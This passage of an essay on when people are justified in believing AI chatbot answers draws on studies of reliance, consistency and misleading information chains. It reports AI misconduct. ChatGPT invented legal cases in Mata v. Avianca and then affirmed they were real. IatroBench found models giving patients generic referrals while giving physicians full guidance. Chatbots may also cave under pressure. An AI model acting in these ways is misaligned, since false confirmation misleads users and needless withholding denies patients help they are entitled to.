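Their example of failed humility is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two American lawyers filed a document citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When others questioned the decisions, one lawyer asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said they were. Checking only the first answer would have missed this second failure. When asked "are you sure?", a chatbot may repeat a false answer, and it may also retract a true one under pressure.

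One of their examples for the condition about injustice bears directly on the sister. They describe IatroBench, a benchmark that gave models the same clinical problem as either a patient's question or a physician's. Across 22 scenarios and five models, the physician's version received more complete guidance. In one case, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on reducing the dose of a medicine safely, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral. An AI judge saw no harm from omission in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful. Because the sister asks without a professional in between, she may not get the part of the answer she needs most.

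Still, a belief can probably be justified without meeting all three conditions. If the chatbot gives the sister an accurate answer and shows her the passage it came from, she seems justified in believing it, even if the chatbot would have told a physician more. The withheld information undermines her belief only if it would have given her a reason for doubt, as the warning about kidney disease would have.

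The framework also concerns a user and an output, but the patient never sees the software. So the physician has to meet the conditions in place of the software, by admitting uncertainty, explaining where the advice came from and taking the patient's questions seriously.

### When a link has reason to mislead

So far, the links in the drug example have made mistakes but have not tried to deceive anyone. In *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) consider chains in which some parties gain by distorting, omitting or inventing information, or by leaving it vague. They argue that such parties exploit the commitments and entitlements that normally make assertions trustworthy, and that talk of echo chambers and spreading misinformation doesn't capture this. They propose ways to audit the chain of inferences behind a public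 claim, and to seek redress when someone has made that chain impossible to audit.

Suppose the drug's manufacturer publishes health pages that look like independent advice, and the sister's chatbot retrieves them. Every sentence on the pages can be accurate, and they can still mislead by describing the one trial with a good result and leaving out the two that found nothing. If such pages would recommend the drug 95% of the time when it works and 60% of the time when it doesn't, their recommendation has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, which would raise a 10% chance that the drug works to about 15%. The sister would draw a much stronger conclusion if she mistook the pages for independent advice.

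Burge allows for this, since his presumption of sincerity lapses when a hearer has special reason to suspect a private interest. But someone who wants to mislead will try to hide that reason, and a chain with several links makes this easy. By the time the claim reaches the sister, it may be in the chatbot's neutral tone, with no mention of the manufacturer. The reason can also be lost without any intent to mislead. If the clinic's summariser leaves out a study's disclosure that the manufacturer paid for it, the pharmacist loses a reason for caution.

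### What a track record can show

If the sister needs positive reasons, she might start with the chatbot's record. Marchal and colleagues include demonstrable competence among the properties that should earn an AI source trust, and current systems can demonstrate a lot of competence. But a record supports a belief only if it covers the right kind of question and success on one occasion is a good guide to success on the next.

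*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues (November 2026), tests the second of these. Its 544 questions are easy for people and were built from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question, their average fell to 86%.

For someone who asks a question once, the single-try figure is the right one to use. If it is 97%, that person has a 97% chance of getting a true answer. The lower figure matters to anyone who treats one good answer as proof that the model will reliably answer the question correctly. The sister might have seen a friend get a correct answer about the drug, then asked in slightly different words and got a wrong one. The lower figure matters even more to a clinic whose patients ask the same question in a hundred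 different ways. For comparison, five independent tries at 97% would all be right only 86% of the time, so even a small error rate can produce a good deal of inconsistency.

Reliability also varies by subject. Before the American elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voting logistics. NPR (November 2026) reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, including about one in three of Claude's, one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

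Answers to questions about voting differ from place to place and can change shortly before an election. In this respect, these questions are more like asking whether a drug is still recommended than like most exam questions. A sister who has used a chatbot for years to settle arguments about history has a long record of its answers, but that record is little evidence of whether it is right about this month's drug guidance. Global reductionism had the same problem, because it gave one verdict on testimony about every subject.

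### Do people rely on AI more when it is right?

Without a suitable record, an end user can try to judge each answer individually. This adds support only if they are more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time. If a user accepts nine answers in ten, whether right or wrong, 80% of the beliefs they form will be true. If they accept 90% of the right answers but only 60% of the wrong ones, that figure rises to about 86%.

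Experiments suggest that people can tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones a little, but that many features of an answer raise their confidence without making them any better at this. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

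*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people that tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the system provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

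Less encouragingly, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that links and citations increased people's trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. The two findings are compatible if sources help people who open them but only reassure people who don't. People trying to answer a question have a reason to open the sources, while people rating their trust in a search result may not. Karnatak and colleagues call the bad case "misinformed deference", in which a user pays attention to misleading signs of reliability.

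An AI system's statements of uncertainty help users under some conditions. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of whom saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right, though they still relied on some wrong answers. The effect was weaker for impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but". Li and Aral, however, found that highlighting the system's confidence made people less willing to trust its results whether that confidence was high or low, which doesn't help them tell good answers from bad.

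A refusal to answer can also be informative, if users know how to interpret it. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a research assistant that answers from a fixed collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, the system declined 40% to 70% of questions, and users took this to mean that it didn't work well. With more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users began to treat a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking. The sister should likewise give more weight to a "yes" from a chatbot that sometimes answers "the trials don't settle this" than to one from a chatbot that never does.

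These experiments measure whether people rely on the right answers, which is close to what a reliabilist wants to know. An evidentialist will also ask why people relied on those answers. Someone who accepts a correct answer because it was long and sounded confident is right by luck, like the juror who reached the right verdict because of the defendant's looks.

### Who stands behind the answer, and what a mistake would cost

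The patient has one reason for belief that the sister lacks, because a clinic backs the advice. Institutional backing is good evidence when the institution would suffer from errors and would find out about them, even if Sparrow and Flenady are wrong to think that machine output is worthless until somebody vouches for it. A clinic meets the first condition, since its physicians can lose their licences. It may not meet the second for a drug like this one, because a stroke that the drug failed to prevent looks like any other stroke. The patient should therefore rely less on the clinic's reputation here than for a painkiller, because people notice when a painkiller fails and come back to complain.

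How much support is enough also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the sister's answer has a 95% chance of being right, and a phone call to a pharmacist would catch four out of five errors. If a mistake would be a hundred times as bad for her as the trouble of calling, the benefit of the call is on average four times the trouble (0.05 × 0.8 × 100). If she had asked when a restaurant closes, and a mistake would be only twice as bad as the trouble of calling, the call would not be worth making.

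Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect what she may believe or only what she should do. Jason Stanley has argued that whether a person knows something can depend on what is at stake for them, so the same evidence might be enough for her to know about the restaurant but not about the drug. On the more traditional view, her evidence supports both beliefs equally well, and the stakes affect only whether she should check a belief before acting on it. On either view, she should check the one about the drug.

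The most useful check is often a narrow question about the asker's own case. If the patient has kidney disease and asks whether the trial included people like them, the physician can look it up and may find the clause that the summariser dropped. The sister can ask the chatbot the same question, but she should also ask it for the passage in the trial article and open the article herself.
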